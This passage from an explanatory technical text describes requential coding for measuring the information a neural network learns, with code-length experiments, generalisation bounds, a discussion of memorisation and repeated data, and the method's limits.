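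Measuring the message's length is much easier than writing the message. One draws each batch directly from the teacher, trains the student on it, and adds up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 1.33 times if the teacher's checkpoints already exist. The result is still the length of a valid code, even though nobody could write the message in practice. The receiver could decode such a message in about the time of one training run. The actual length varies around the expected length, but Qiu and colleagues estimate with 99% confidence that the variation is below 1% for a network with 100 million parameters.

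### Code lengths for text and images

The experiments applied requential coding to transformers with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The data were OpenWebText split into characters, greyscale CIFAR-5M images split into pixels, and web text from FineWeb split into word pieces. At 32 bits per parameter, such a network takes up 3.2 billion bits, and the prequential codes were even longer.

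Storing the weights at 4 bits per parameter would take 400 million bits. The requential codes were shorter than this on all three datasets, and much shorter on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M. The comparison favours the 4-bit code because it leaves out any harm that rounding the weights does to predictions. Per token, the requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits as the prequential code. Its length was also well below the area under the loss curve.

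The next experiment compared networks of different sizes, from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M and up to 1 billion on FineWeb. Larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the smallest network's final loss. For the larger networks, the code length fell well below 1 bit per parameter, the minimum achievable by rounding each weight separately.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar result for ensembles, averaging the predictions of up to eight networks with 77 million parameters each, all trained on the same generated data. The ensemble of eight needed fewer bits to reach a single network's final loss than the single network did.

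A small network does not necessarily contain more information than a large one with the same loss. Larger networks and ensembles use more computation to produce and decode their codes. Qiu and colleagues think smaller networks could be compressed further with more computation, for example by using a larger network to encode their training data.

### From a short code to a guarantee

A short code also limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and Δ, and the n training examples are independent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

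R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

holds for every network h at once. R(h) is its expected loss on new data, R̂(h) is its average training loss, and L(h) is the length of its code in bits. The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among all possible networks, and each one gets a share proportional to 2^(−L(h)). Few networks have short codes, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the data by luck.

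For the network that memorised 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels, L(h) is at least about 166,000 bits. The formula then adds at least 1.07 to the network's training error, so it correctly gives no guarantee about the error on new images. If a network with no training errors had a code of 10,000 bits, its error on new images would be at most about 26%.

Tokens in a text are not independent, so language models need a different version:

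R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C.

V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ depends on how much the loss varies between tokens. C is essentially L(h) ln 2 divided by the number of real training tokens. The guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed version of the network, which gives every token at least a small probability.

With 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for making the best use of a computing budget, and a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, a code of 4 bits per parameter adds about 2.0 nats to the training loss, while a code of 1 bit adds 0.64. These figures leave out the term with Σ. Requential codes came to roughly 1 bit per parameter at this ratio. The requential bounds are tighter than even an idealised version of the best earlier bounds, which appeared in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* and relied on 4-bit weights.

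The requential bounds also improved as networks grew. On OpenWebText, with 2 billion training tokens, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 nats for a network with 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 nats for one with 247 million. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the gap between training loss and guaranteed loss fell to 0.26 nats for the largest network. The formula above, with V = 96 characters, then implies a code of at most about half a bit per parameter.

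Except in the smallest networks, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power law. If this trend continued indefinitely, the guaranteed gap would shrink to zero. Qiu and colleagues fitted the law to only five networks, so this is an extrapolation.

The bound limits how much of a low training loss can come from memorised noise. However, it counts every bit in the code equally, so it is also weaker for a network that has learned a lot of real structure.

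### Random strings, repeating strings, images and text

The most direct test of whether the code measures structure used four datasets of 5 billion tokens each: uniformly random strings, strings with a trivial repeating pattern, images and text. The requential codes were short for the random and repeating strings, substantially longer for images, and longest for text.

The formula explains why the two codes are short. A teacher trained only on new random strings can't learn to predict them, so its predictions and the student's both stay close to uniform, and the divergence between them is small. On repeating strings, the teacher soon has nothing more to learn, and the student catches up, so the divergence shrinks.

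The other codes failed the same test. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text because the entropy of the data made up most of its length. Rounding the weights to between 1 and 4 bits gives the same size for every dataset. (The upper figure is close to the measured memorisation capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.)

This is good evidence that unpredictability in the data does not by itself lengthen a requential code, but much weaker evidence that the code leaves out memorised noise. Qiu and colleagues trained for a single pass specifically to avoid memorisation, so the network trained on random strings probably contained very little noise for the code to leave out.

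If a network has memorised random data, its requential code must contain all the memorised bits, as must any code that lets the receiver rebuild the network. Random CIFAR10 labels, for example, account for 166,000 bits.

### Repeated data

Another experiment allowed memorisation by training for several passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the code grew, and the terms of the bound that depend on its length rose faster than the loss fell. The guaranteed loss was therefore lowest after about one pass. Qiu and colleagues think the network was gradually overfitting by memorising more and more of its training data. A 4-bit copy of the weights would be the same size after every pass, so its size could not reveal such overfitting.

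A growing code does not by itself show that a network has memorised noise, though. Every term in the sum is zero or more, so the code also grows when a network trains on new data and learns only structure. A network on its second pass may still be learning general patterns, and these bits are added to the code in the same way. The bound is also only an upper limit on the loss on new data, so a rise in the bound does not prove that the loss rose.

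Telling the two cases apart requires the loss on new data. If the code grows by a million bits and this loss falls, at least some of the new bits are probably structure. If the loss stays the same or rises, most of them are probably memorised noise or random changes in the weights. The length of a requential code thus measures what a network has absorbed without counting the entropy of its data or the unused capacity of its weights, but it does not show how much of that is structure and how much is memorised noise.

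### Remaining limits

The code describes the student exactly, but not the teacher. To apply it to an existing network, one has to use that network as the teacher and train a new student to imitate it. The student is a lossy copy, so the code leaves out any details that the original network memorised and the student doesn't pick up.

The new training run also takes a lot of compute. Finzi and colleagues found that requential coding typically took 2 to 10 times as long as the prequential estimate, which needs only an ordinary loss curve. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally provides a signal for each batch that takes little compute and could directly guide training.

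Later work has therefore used the area under the loss curve, which takes less compute to estimate, with mixed results. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) searches for programs that generate useful training data for language models. The area was larger, on average, for programs written by language models than for hand-written ones. But in two of three searches, the final program had a smaller area than an earlier one, even though models trained on its data predicted real text better. It is unknown whether requential codes would rank these programs better.

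The code never gets shorter when the student forgets something, a weakness it shares with the area under the loss curve. Qiu and colleagues regard removing forgotten information from the code as an open problem.

### Requential codes on the five checks

Repetitive data score low, as do random data after a single pass. But the second check requires a network that has memorised random data, and the code must fail for such a network. One could instead record the code length at which a student first matches the original network's loss on new data. For memorised random labels, an untrained student that gives every class the same probability already does at least as well, so the score would be about zero. With real data, the student might still pick up some memorised noise before it matched that loss.

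Text and images scored higher than both random and repeating strings, so the measure passes the third check, provided the networks have memorised little. A network that has memorised enough random data could still have a longer code than one that has learned a simple rule.

Requential coding does better on the fourth check than any of the other codes for a whole network. Larger networks could have shorter codes at the same loss, and images scored below text despite their higher entropy. The ranking compares equal numbers of tokens, so, like the epiplexity rankings in the previous section, it depends on what counts as a token.

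The code partly passes the fifth check, because it describes a particular network well enough to rebuild it. But its length also depends on the path of training and the choice of teachers. If two students end up with identical weights, one can still have a longer code because its teacher's predictions differed more from its own during training.
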